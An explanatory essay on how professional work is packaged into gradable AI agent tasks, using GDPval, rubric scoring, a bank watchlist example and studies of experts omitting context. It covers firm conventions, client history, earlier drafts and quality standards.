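# Unstated workplace context in AI agent tasks built from professional work

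## From finished work to a gradable task

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out work in steps, such as opening files, running calculations and writing documents. Developers test and train agents on tasks, each with an instruction and a way to score the result. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, but office workflows such as filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets are now a major growth area, according to the research group Epoch AI.

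Many office tasks start from something a professional has already produced, such as a memo, a financial model or a care plan. The professional then turns it into an exercise that an agent can attempt and a grader can score, a step called packaging. Packaging is part of the industry in which experts teach and grade AI models. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) cites an estimate of at least $17 billion for that industry. One company, Mercor, works with tens of thousands of experts in fields including medicine, law and finance.

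Unstated context is anything the expert who did the original work relied on that the written instruction does not mention, such as how the firm wants its figures presented, what the client rejected last time, or how good the work had to be. Some of it may be in the attached files, and some may exist only in the expert's head. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which the expert could not fully put into words even if asked. Leaving context out can make a task harder, which may be fair, but it can also change which answer counts as right.

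### Packaging a memo

In an invented example, a bank keeps a watchlist of borrowers that it monitors more closely. A borrower goes on it if its debt exceeds 3.5 times its yearly earnings. A manager asks an analyst whether one borrower belongs on the list. The borrower has debt of 60, cash of 12 and earnings of 16, all in millions.

Gross leverage is debt divided by earnings, 60/16 or 3.75, which would put the borrower on the list. But analysts at this bank subtract cash from debt before they divide, a convention nobody there has ever written down. Net leverage is (60 − 12)/16, or 3.0, which keeps the borrower off the list. The analyst writes a short memo that reports 3.0 and recommends no listing, and the manager accepts it.

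The analyst later chooses the memo from other past work to turn into a task for an AI agent. The analyst first writes the request, which is the instruction the agent will receive: write a one-page memo on whether this borrower belongs on the watchlist, given a limit of debt of 3.5 times earnings. The files attached to the request are called the reference bundle, and here they are only the borrower's accounts. Last, the analyst needs a way to grade the agent's memo. One option is to compare it with the original memo, which then serves as the gold deliverable, meaning the expert's own work product. The other is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a person or a model to check.

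The agent sees the request and the accounts, but not the memo or the rubric. The bank's convention shaped the gold deliverable, and would shape any rubric the analyst drew from that deliverable, but it does not appear in anything the agent can read.

### GDPval as a documented case

OpenAI has documented in some detail how it packaged professional work into tasks for GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and rental clerks. They took the nine sectors that contribute most to US output and picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average.

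Each GDPval task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the work product requested. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that some deliverables are existing pieces of work and others are similar pieces that experts constructed. Contributors also had to keep confidential material out. Where reviewers spotted some, the contributor replaced it with realistic fictional data, as Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the longer version of their 2026 conference paper.

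The median task takes a professional about four hours by the experts' own estimates, and the longest takes 605. But about a third of the tasks need no reference file, and the median number of files is one, so the agent learns most of what it learns about the job from the request.

### Two ways to grade

A memo has no answer key, so GDPval mainly grades by pairwise comparison. Experts from the relevant occupation receive the request, the reference files and the competing deliverables without labels, then rank the deliverables. The gold deliverable, produced by a human expert, is one of the competitors, so an agent can beat it. A win for the agent scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, and experts who grade the same pair still often disagree.

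Rubrics divide the judgement into separate criteria. Gold reports that experts at Mercor write the rubric after consulting others in their field, then grade the model's responses against it. GDPval also has rubrics, mainly to support an automated grader. OpenAI says the task writers wrote them. According to the longer paper's fuller account, experts trained in rubric writing drafted them, another expert from the same occupation reviewed each one, and a model suggested refinements for an expert to check.

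To turn a rubric into a single number, the grader needs weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a typical formula. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. A language model acting as verifier marks *g* = 1 if the criterion holds for the response and *g* = 0 if it does not. The score is

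$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score adds up the weights of the good properties the response has and the bad properties it avoids. This sum is divided by the total weight of all the properties, so the score is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose the bank analyst writes four criteria from the original memo. Two agents then attempt the task. One uses gross leverage and lists the borrower, and the other uses net leverage and leaves it out.

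| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Gross memo: does it hold? | Net memo: does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends keeping the borrower off the watchlist | 5 | No | Yes |
| Reports leverage of 3.0 times earnings | 3 | No | Yes |
| Compares the ratio with the 3.5 limit | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Misstates debt, cash or earnings | −1 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **0.2** | **1.0** |

The gross memo earns 2 out of 10 points, 1 for citing the limit and 1 for correct arithmetic. It loses the other 8 because it leaves out one subtraction that wasn't in the request.

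### What the score is for

In a talk for the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025), Will Brown described an environment as a harness (the software through which a model works) together with tasks and rewards. A developer can use the same task and score to measure a model's results or to train the model on the rewards its attempts earn.

Evaluation is the simpler use, since it only requires running the model on every task and averaging the scores. For GDPval's main results, Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on each of 220 public tasks and had three experts grade each sample. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human deliverable.

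That figure is now old. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports results on an internal GDPval v2, made of long workflows from real projects in sectors such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

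The other use is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. Say a model makes eight attempts at the watchlist task, six with gross leverage and two with net. Under the rubric above, each gross memo earns 0.2 and each net memo earns 1.0, so the average across all eight is 0.4. A common method compares each attempt with the average of its group. The net memos are 0.6 above the average and the gross memos 0.2 below it, so training pushes the model towards subtracting cash without giving it a reason.

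A program can compute the reward when a task has an exact answer, and rubrics extend the method to tasks that don't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models in medicine and science. Its best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of health-related responses, than training on a judge's single overall rating. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which expert-written rubrics replaced programmatic checks and the gains carried over to agent benchmarks outside the training set. OpenAI also gave an experimental version of GPT-5 further training to see whether its performance on GDPval would improve, and it did.

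Training on rubrics improves what the criteria list, though unevenly, so developers who do it have good reason to care what goes into them. *Autorubric* (2026) includes a small training run on 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts stayed unmet. The run used general instruction-following prompts and a small model, so the pattern may not carry over to credit memos.

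### Checking that the context is sufficient

GDPval relied on reviewers, not just the task writer, to decide whether a request contained enough context. A model first screened each submission for problems such as missing files or work that looked too simple. A generalist reviewer then checked it against the project's requirements. Next, a reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative and confirmed that another member of the occupation could complete it with the context given. A third expert sent comments back to the writer until the task met the standard. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average.

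The occupational reviewer's check bears most directly on unstated context. It should catch a request that depends on a missing spreadsheet, but it might well miss the watchlist convention. A credit analyst from another bank can read the accounts, divide 60 by 16 and write a competent memo, so the task can be completed and nothing looks missing. A careful reviewer could ask whether "debt" means gross or net, since lenders use both. But Patwardhan and colleagues describe no step in which the reviewer does the task unaided and compares the result with the gold deliverable, which would be the step most likely to expose the difference.

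The experts who graded the deliverables also rated about 89% of the requests well specified, about 8% underspecified and about 2% overspecified. The shares were nearly the same in the full set and the public subset. Roughly 110 of the 1,320 tasks were therefore underspecified, which is not many for requests that people wrote by hand.

"Well specified" meant that the instructions closely matched real-world expectations of clarity and detail. A task can meet that standard and still be underspecified in a stricter sense, if its request and files leave open a choice that affects its grade. A manager who writes "debt of 3.5 times earnings" is being as clear as managers usually are, so the watchlist request could easily be rated well specified despite leaving such a choice open. A grader may also mark down a terse request even though the missing detail doesn't affect the grade. The 8% is therefore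 a poor estimate of how many GDPval tasks are underspecified in the stricter sense, and the true share could be higher or lower.

GDPval also avoids some of the hardest cases by excluding tasks that require personally identifiable information, proprietary software, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge. One example of tacit knowledge is the gut feeling that Alice Chiao, a doctor who trains models through Mercor, described to Gold, which comes from sitting with a patient and noticing something beyond the history and the lab values. The paper says that GDPval's prompts give a task's full context, whereas finding out the context at work often takes effort, and GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were shortened. GDPval's results therefore apply to work whose context an expert could mostly write down. There is no obvious reason to expect task collections with lighter review to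 capture unstated context better.

The watchlist memo would fit within that scope. The analyst could explain its convention in one sentence if asked, so the convention is not tacit. If the request never mentions the convention, it is unclear which answer a grader should accept. An agent that reports 3.75 and lists the borrower has read the accounts correctly and applied the limit as written, while one that reports 3.0 has done what the bank would do, possibly by luck.

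## What the expert knew: firm conventions, client history, earlier drafts and quality standards

The bank's habit of subtracting cash from debt is one example of unstated context, and most professional work depends on several kinds at once. A firm convention is a way of doing something that an organisation or team uses consistently, although other ways would be defensible. Client history is any past dealings between the expert's side and a particular client that affect what the client expects or will accept. An earlier draft is a previous version of the same deliverable, or last year's edition of a recurring one, with its comments and deletions. A quality standard is how accurate, thoroughly checked and polished the work must be before the person responsible will approve it.

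Asking what would make a requirement disappear usually helps to tell these four kinds of context apart. A firm convention stops applying when the expert changes firms, and client history when the client changes. A choice made in an earlier draft applies only to that document. A quality standard depends on who approves the work, or on the professional rules the approver must apply.

| Kind | What it fixes in the deliverable | Where it lives | Who shares it | How fast it goes out of date |
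|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm convention | Method, format and wording | A style guide, old work or colleagues' habits | The firm or one team, sometimes most of the profession | Usually over years |
| Client history | What this client expects, has agreed to or has given up | Emails, call notes or one person's memory | The people who deal with the client | When the facts, the contract or the people change |
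| Earlier drafts | Which options are already closed | Tracked changes and comments, or a deleted file | The writer and the reviewers | Often with the next version |
| Quality standard | How much checking and precision is enough | Professional rules, checklists or a reviewer's head | The whole profession, or a single reviewer | Slowly for a rule, with each new reviewer for a habit |

Commercial law sorts unstated context in a similar way, because courts have to interpret contracts that leave something open. New York's commercial code separates practices by who shares them (New York State Senate, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, 2014). A usage of trade is common to a place or occupation, a course of dealing comes from two parties' earlier transactions, and a course of performance comes from their conduct under the present contract. If these conflict, the practice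 closer to the present contract takes priority, but the contract's express words override all of them. A bank's private habit fits none of these categories, since the other side has no way of knowing about it.

### A comma in Maine

A house style can affect what a document means. People who draft laws in Maine leave out the serial comma, the one before the last item in a list. One Maine statute denied overtime pay for the canning, processing, storing or "packing for shipment or distribution" of perishable food, among other activities. Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy distributed such food but did not pack it. Without a comma after "shipment", "distribution" could be read as a separate activity, which would deny the drivers overtime, or as a purpose of packing, which would leave them outside the exemption.

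The missing comma would prove nothing to someone who knew that the house style was to leave it out. Barron (2017), writing for a US appeals court in *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, gave that argument some weight but pointed to a proviso in Maine's drafting manual, which warns drafters to take care when an item in the series has a modifier. The court found the text ambiguous and sided with the drivers, because Maine law resolves such doubts in favour of the workers its wage rules protect. Marcello (2022), in *The Case of the Serial Comma*, says the case is popularly known as "the $10 Million Serial-Comma Case" and attributes the cost to a drafter's punctuation error. But omitting the comma was normal, so if the drafter meant "distribution" as a separate item, the mistake was to miss the exception for items with modifiers.

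In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that organisations tend to record what staff should normally do, but not the cases where doing it went wrong. In their example, the rule is to empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution, but an experienced employee remembers the customer who only wanted a refund figure and grew angrier with each expression of sympathy. The argument is conceptual and they don't test it, but it builds on field research. They cite Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, who told each other "war stories" about faults that the official documentation did not cover.

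Conventions can also exist long before anyone records them. Maine statutes from 1965 already omit the serial comma, while the edition of the manual that the court cited dates from 2009. In software firms, some conventions are never recorded, and *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes team practices that exist only as "tribal knowledge". Written instructions for coding agents may change often. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 such files, which found that they change like configuration code rather than documentation.

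### What the client has already accepted

Suppose a supply contract requires delivery on the first of each month, but for a year the supplier delivers on the fifth and the buyer knowingly accepts this without objecting. Under New York's Uniform Commercial Code, this conduct is relevant evidence that the buyer has waived the original date. A lawyer who has read only the contract and doesn't know this history might write a confident memo that the supplier is in breach, missing the possible waiver.

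Auditors carry client history from one year to the next, but their rules limit how far they can rely on it, because it can go out of date. An auditor may want to reuse last year's evidence about a company's controls, the checks it uses to catch errors in its accounts. Under *AS 2301* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company audits, the auditor should then consider whether the account has a history of errors, whether the control has changed and whether key people have left. The auditor also needs some evidence from the current year, however well the control worked before.

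Much client history never reaches a file like the auditor's. A firm can try to keep a directory of who knows what, but *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) cites earlier research that found such directories become outdated once busy people stop updating them.

### Last year's version

Many professional documents begin as copies of earlier ones. An audit workpaper, in which an auditor records evidence and conclusions, may already contain last year's evidence and risk ratings where this year's should go. According to *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, auditors are more likely to keep the old ratings when they work this way than when they start from a blank form and consult last year's in a separate file. This tendency is a key cause of wrong ratings for risks that have changed. An earlier version can save an expert from reconsidering settled questions,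 but it can also lead the expert to keep an outdated judgment.

Drafts also matter because a finished document doesn't show what was cut. If a partner at a law firm strikes a paragraph from a memo, someone who reads only the gold deliverable can't tell whether the partner rejected the point or nobody thought of it.

### What the reviewer will let through

Auditors expect the figures in a set of accounts to tie to the ledger, meaning that they agree with the records behind them. The PCAOB requires auditors to reconcile the financial statements with the underlying accounting records and to examine any material adjustments made while the company prepared the statements. A manager asking a colleague to do the work would be unlikely to mention that the figures must tie, because any auditor should already know it.

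Individual reviewers also add their own expectations. In *Perspectives about audit review notes*, Kindy and Udeh surveyed 56 US auditors about the comments supervisors made on their work. They sorted the comments into five types, including error corrections and points about accounting standards. The most widely reported type was "reviewer preferences and stylization", which 35 auditors (62.5%) had received. One respondent complained that these preferences vary from year to year and from auditor to auditor.

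The survey relied on memory and counted the people who had received each type of note, so it doesn't show what share of all notes concerned preferences. Fourteen auditors said they learned most from notes about preferences, more than chose any other type, though the differences between types were not statistically significant. Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman's field study of public-sector audits, *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, found that review hours varied with the reviewer's style as well as with company size and time pressure.

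### All four in the watchlist memo

Suppose the borrower in the watchlist memo has 12 million in cash, 9 million of which its accounts label as customer deposits. Last year the borrower showed the bank contracts that let it spend the deposits freely, and the bank agreed by email to count them. A careful outsider who didn't know this might assume the borrower can't spend the deposits and subtract only the other 3 million from debt. An analyst who knew both the firm's convention of subtracting cash from debt and the client's history would subtract all 12 million.

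The analyst's first draft had a paragraph about what would happen if earnings fell by a quarter, to 12 million. Net leverage would then be 48/12, or 4.0, which is over the limit of 3.5. The manager struck the paragraph out without comment, and the final memo contains no forecast. The manager's quality standards also require each figure to agree with the accounts and have a page reference beside it.

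An agent would need both the convention and the email to have good reason to report the bank's answer of 3.0. With only the convention, it could reasonably compute (60 − 3)/16, or 3.56, and with only the email, 60/16, or 3.75. Either result could lead it to put the borrower on the list. Li and Zhao describe this kind of problem as knowing which variable matters without knowing its value in the present case.

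### Who shares it, who wrote it down and what it changes

The four kinds describe where a requirement comes from. Whether it is fair to hold an agent to it depends partly on how widely people share it. Profession-wide context is what any competent member of the occupation would bring to the job. Firm-specific context belongs to one organisation or to something smaller, such as a team, a reviewer or a client relationship. New York's code gives weight to trade practices of which the parties "are or should be aware", which is a useful test here. A credit analyst should know that figures must match the accounts, but cannot know another bank's private ratio.

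Bank regulation provides some of the conventions that credit analysts share. In *Credit ratings*, for instance, the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook defines "watch credits" as loans that are currently protected from loss but potentially weak, but it doesn't specify how a bank should measure weakness. In *Rating Credit Risk*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes its guidance as generic and expects a bank's rating system to reflect the bank's own lending. The idea of a watchlist is thus familiar across the profession, but the ratio used to compile one may be specific to a single bank.

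If someone has written the context down, the task writer could attach the document, although an agent might still fail to find the relevant line. Sundaresan describes how teams that work apart invent different names for the same thing, so searches miss knowledge the organisation holds. For example, a bank's policy might call net leverage "adjusted gearing". Context that nobody has written down, such as the cash convention, isn't necessarily tacit.

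The last distinction is between context that affects whether the answer is correct and context that affects only whether the approver likes it. Context affects correctness if ignoring it could give the recipient a false belief or lead to the wrong decision, and only approval if the deliverable would be just as sound either way. Surgeons call a breach of a superior's personal rules a quasi-normative error. The Association for Academic Surgery's essay *Quasi-Normative Error* credits the term to the sociologist Charles Bosk, who used it for errors that are "eccentric and attending-specific" (an attending is the senior surgeon in charge). The essay's author trained under two thoracic surgeons, one who wanted chest tubes secured with a silk stitch and a dry dressing, and another who wanted a different suture and a Vaseline gauze. Neither would accept the other's way, while the trauma surgeons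 at the same hospital had no preference.

Even experts can find it hard to separate what is correct from what they prefer. *How Do Thresholds of Principle and Preference Influence Surgeon Assessments of Learner Performance?* (2018) reports interviews with all 11 surgeons in one division, who each assessed the same eight video clips of a trainee removing a kidney. The surgeons shared five general principles, such as making safe progress and handling tissue appropriately, but they disagreed about whether a given clip met a principle and how the trainee could improve. *The Sequence of Steps*, a review of surgical training, notes that trainees struggle to tell a mandatory step from a surgeon's preference. An agent has even less information for making this distinction if it can only copy the gold deliverable's format or learn from a rubric's score.

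For the watchlist memo the distinctions come out as follows.

| Requirement (invented) | Kind | Who shares it | Written down? | Effect of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract cash from debt | Firm convention | The bank | No | Ratio of 3.75 and the opposite recommendation |
| Count the deposits as cash | Client history | The bank and the borrower | In an email | Ratio of 3.56 and the opposite recommendation |
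| Leave out the forecast | Earlier draft | The analyst and the manager | The deletion is, the reason isn't | Depends on the reason |
| Match every figure to the accounts | Quality standard | The profession | Yes | Wrong figures |
| Give page references | Quality standard | The manager | No | A sound memo that the manager likes less |

### Unwritten rules in software

The effect of missing context is clearer in code than in memos, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, ran a coding agent on tasks from specialised software projects, and it solved 19.1% of them. When they gave it the source code of every existing component that a correct solution would depend on, the success rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of what it had learned about those components produced a relative gain of only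 4.8%.

In one task, the agent had to set up a system that finds relevant text for a language model. Its code ran without error but failed every test because it broke two unwritten rules. First, the project puts each user's query into a template before converting it to numbers for comparison, so the stored text has to go through the same template. The agent skipped that step. Second, other parts of the software look up their language model in a shared register. The agent never added its model, so those parts silently fell back on a default.

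Jiang and colleagues draw three properties of what they call tacit knowledge from failures like these. It is latent until someone does the work and gets it wrong. It is dispersed, with parts of one rule spread over several components. And an agent that lacks it doesn't notice, so it never looks for it. All three fit the watchlist memo. The convention would surface when the manager returned a memo based on gross leverage. The correct ratio depends on both a habit and an email, and the gross ratio looks plausible enough that an agent would see no reason to look further.

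Jiang and colleagues' remedy has the agent rewrite existing functions, compare its results with the originals and save a note about each difference. The system then shows the agent the relevant notes when it opens related code. This raised the success rate to 32.1%. A version that took its notes straight from the source code, without the rewriting practice, still reached 27.5%, so the knowledge may be easier to extract from the code than the preliminary experiments suggested. Since the notes put this knowledge into ordinary written text, much of what Jiang and colleagues call tacit is better described as unwritten.

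Two engineers then classified a random sample of 75 notes. Business rules made up 34.7% and purely stylistic preferences only 4.0%. This looks very different from the auditors' experience of review notes, but the system collects notes by comparing program outputs, which stylistic preferences seldom change, whereas human reviewers can comment on anything they dislike. Neither figure is a good guide to how much of the unstated context in office work affects correctness.

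People who join a firm face the same problem. Bakal describes enterprise engineers who guess at a convention, get it wrong and need a senior colleague to correct them, and says agents go through the same cycle. He relates this to Cohen and Levinthal's argument that an organisation's ability to absorb new knowledge depends on the related knowledge it already has. Technical skill alone does not provide that background. Li and Zhao point to a similar problem in a hospital, where several AI tools with high measured accuracy disappointed staff until managers looked at what the experts did beyond the facts the tools captured.

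### Conventions, preferences and deletions that are hard to classify

Some conventions are standard in most of a profession but not all of it. Barron cites an analysis that found only seven US states, including Maine, either prohibit the serial comma or do not require it. Both houses of Congress call for the comma in their drafting manuals. A drafter who followed the majority practice after moving from Washington to Maine would get the house style wrong.

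The New York code treats a practice as a usage of trade if people follow it regularly enough to justify expecting it in the transaction in question, even if not everyone follows it. By that reasoning, an agent acts reasonably when it follows a majority convention unless the request or files show that the firm does otherwise, even if the firm turns out to be an exception. Choosing between gross and net leverage is harder because lenders use both. Where neither has a clear majority, there is no default, and the choice is firm-specific in practice.

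A client's preference can also contradict good practice, and some duties are not the client's to waive. An audit client that has never cared whether its accounts match its ledger can't release the auditor from checking, because investors rely on the audit too. Contract law ranks the parties' past dealings with each other above the customs of their trade, but that ranking is for interpreting their agreement and doesn't let them change such duties.

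Whether to follow a client's preference over standard practice therefore depends on whom the practice protects. If a client dislikes executive summaries, the report can omit one, and a professional who insists on including it serves the client worse. If the practice protects someone else, a deliverable that follows the preference is unsound even if it pleases the client. Some cases fall in between, such as a client who wants a financial model with typed-in numbers where a professional would use formulas. The main risk falls on the client, and a sensible expert might comply and add a warning. The request would need to mention that preference, because a grader from the same profession would otherwise probably mark the typed-in numbers as an error.

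Another difficulty is that draft histories can show what someone rejected without showing why. Oakhurst argued that Maine's legislators had modelled the overtime exemption on a 1961 provision, which plainly listed "distributing" as a separate activity. The newer text dropped a preposition and changed the word to "distribution", which made the meaning less clear. Barron reasoned that legislators who wanted to keep the old meaning would have had no reason to make these changes. Yet he conceded that none of the evidence was decisive, so the court still had to guess at the purpose of the changes.

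The manager's reason for deleting the forecast from the watchlist memo is also missing. Perhaps the forecast pushed the memo past one page, in which case a shorter one that fits would be fine. Perhaps the bank decides on listings from reported figures alone, and a projected ratio of 4.0 would invite the wrong decision. Or the manager may have found a fall of a quarter arbitrary. Part of this problem is what Gabriel Szulanski, whose work Bakal summarises, calls "causal ambiguity", or uncertainty about why a practice works. He found that it is one of the main things that stop knowledge from moving between parts of a company. With the old draft in the reference bundle, the agent could see that the manager had cut the forecast, but it would need the manager's reason to know whether a different forecast would be welcome.

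## Why experts leave this context out

The analyst could have described the cash convention in one sentence and attached the email about the deposits. Experts who package their own work leave out such details for several reasons. They may think the context is too obvious to mention, have no right to share it, or be short of time. Some context is also hard to put into words, and a reviewer with the same training may not notice the gap. These causes overlap, but they call for different remedies.

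### Too obvious to mention

People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tracked this error as people learned. Their 131 participants answered the same 40 trivia questions in three rounds. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what share of other participants would know it without studying. Tullis and Feder compared these estimates with the scores of 100 other people who had received no feedback.

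As participants learned the answers, their average estimate moved further from the truth, and they got worse at telling which questions novices would find hard. Both effects were fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations between the first and third rounds. The second probably matters more when packaging work as a task, because an analyst who slightly overestimates everyone's knowledge can explain everything a little more, but one who can't tell which parts are hard doesn't know where to add explanation.

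Tullis and Feder found that participants could at first use their own struggle with a question to judge its difficulty, but this helped much less once they had learned the answers. Making them rely less on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates, which contradicts the theory that the trouble comes from failing to set that knowledge aside. Similarly, an analyst who has subtracted cash from debt for ten years may no longer remember having to learn to do it.

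Guidance that simply tells authors to think of their reader may not work. Tullis and Feder cite experiments in which neither explicit warnings about the bias nor instructions to focus on the other person's perspective reduced it. In a study of accounting decisions, rewards and penalties did not help either.

An expert's assurance that a request is complete is also weak evidence that it is. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments in which people believed they communicated better by email than they did, although these concerned tone and emotion more than facts. In *The Curse of Expertise*, which is more relevant, people felt more able to explain topics they knew well, but were surprised by the limits of their understanding once they tried. Better-educated participants judged themselves accurately on topics they were only familiar with, but not on topics from their college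 major.

### How much surgeons leave out

Some of the clearest measurements of what experts omit come from surgery. Researchers there use cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods that draw out the steps and decisions in a task, including those the expert no longer thinks about. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, to junior trainees. The surgeons were asked to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory. Finally, an interviewer who had reviewed the recordings asked each surgeon what they had decided during the procedure and why.

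The researchers drew up two checklists from the interviews, one of 26 essential steps and one of 16 decisions. They then counted how many of these steps and decisions each surgeon had covered while teaching.

| | Said what to do | Explained how to do it | Mentioned the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attributed the omissions to practice, which lets people carry out steps without conscious attention and so makes the steps hard to recall.

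Two other studies found similar omissions. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. Three further surgeons took part in the interviews used to build the reference list. While teaching, the experts omitted an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, surgeons who described an emergency shunt procedure without aids omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A cognitive task analysis with one surgeon gave a more complete and accurate account than several surgeons' unaided descriptions.

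These percentages are rough, since each study involved only a few surgeons. In the colonoscopy study, the same three people supplied both the teaching and the checklist. Not every omission matters. The checklist includes obtaining the patient's consent and lubricating the instrument, which a trainee may well know already. Similarly, a competent agent writing a credit memo can match the figures to the accounts without being told. But one of the decisions is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, which a trainee can't safely guess.

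Office work also differs from surgery in that someone who writes a request can reread it, while a surgeon teaches during an operation. The surgical figure therefore doesn't show that experts leave out 70% of the decisions behind a memo. But in office work too, decisions are probably easier to leave out than actions. A finished memo shows the ratio of 3.0 but not the choice between gross and net debt.

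Experts leave out less when prompted. In the cricothyrotomy interviews, they described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. The surgeons could describe the extra steps once asked, so those steps were unstated but not tacit. Even with prompting, the average expert left out a third of a list that surgeons had helped compile. Interviewing a second expert may therefore recover more than asking the first one more questions. If the missing context is a firm's conventions, the second expert would have to come from the same firm.

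### What the author may not share

Sometimes the expert knows what context is missing but can't share it. A client's email may be confidential, a care plan contains personal data, and a firm's templates and rating models usually belong to the employer. There is less evidence for this cause, and it comes mainly from the rules of task collections. As described earlier, GDPval kept confidential material out of its tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues add that they used fictitious names for private individuals and removed anything from the public tasks that could identify the expert who wrote them.

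Withholding experts' identities and using fictional clients are necessary precautions, but they can remove context along with the names. Knowing who an expert is may help a reader identify the employer and therefore the conventions used there. A fictional client has only the history that the task writer invents.

Suppose the analyst replaces the borrower with an invented company but keeps the figures, including the 9 million in cash labelled as customer deposits. The real email about the deposits stays in the bank's archive, and the analyst doesn't think to write a fictional one. The gold deliverable, adapted from the original memo, still counts all 12 million, but this no longer has any basis because the invented company never agreed anything with the bank. A careful agent that knew the cash convention would subtract only 3 million and correctly report 3.56 based on the evidence it had.

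Experts can remove confidential material without losing the context a task needs. The analyst usually has to protect the client's identity and the document itself, but not the general kind of fact it contains. A two-line invented email in which the borrower confirms that it may spend the deposits would restore what the memo relied on. A bank might object to the release of its full rating model, but it would have little reason to keep "subtract cash from debt" secret. Substitution works less well when the task depends on specific details, as in a contract shaped by months of negotiation. It isn't clear how often task authors write such substitutes or how much context they lose when they don't.

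### Little time, and reviewers who fill the same gaps

Uncovering unstated context takes far longer than writing a request. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. At that rate, capturing the expertise behind the median GDPval task, which takes about four hours to complete, would take 120 to 140 hours. The actual time might be lower, since their own study of three surgeons took about 30 hours in total. Even so, developers are unlikely to spend that long on each of a thousand tasks.

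Being rushed may also change what people think to say. *Supporting and Hindering Knowledge Communication* reviews research in which people under time pressure filter information faster and, if the stress is too high, ignore relevant parts of it. It also cites Horton and Keysar, who found that speakers in a hurry tended to describe things from their own point of view. Someone with a week to write a task is under milder pressure, so the comparison is loose.

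Developers rely on reviewers to catch what task writers miss. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited GDPval's reviewers mainly from the experts who had written the best tasks. These reviewers will spot a request no manager would make, but they can fill in much of the missing context without noticing that it's missing.

People who have a lot in common seem especially prone to leaving context out. In an experiment by Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), participants following a friend's directions looked at and reached for an object the speaker couldn't see more often than those following a stranger's. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon describes another experiment, in which speakers learned names for a set of shapes and then had to direct a partner to the right one. If the partner knew most of the names, speakers tended to use a name even when the partner had never learned it, and those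 pairs were almost twice as likely to need extra questions. Keysar compared them to two doctors who have never met but assume that they share a broad base of knowledge. Later experiments suggest that speakers keep better track of what is shared if they learned it together with their partner, but an author and a reviewer from different firms haven't had the chance to learn together.

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) studied real hospital hand-offs in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*. They interviewed junior doctors in paediatrics after one shift had briefed the next, and the outgoing doctors predicted what the incoming doctors would name as the important information about each patient. According to Medindia's *Miscommunication Common During Patient Hand offs in Hospital*, the outgoing doctor's most important item didn't get across 60% of the time.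 In most cases the incoming doctor also didn't understand the reasons for certain decisions. Yet both sides rated the communication very highly.

These doctors had similar training and worked in the same hospital, so they had more in common than most task authors and reviewers. A written request gives the reader more time than a briefing at the end of a night shift. Still, the incoming doctors gave high ratings and felt well informed even when they had missed the main point, and reviewers could make the same mistake.

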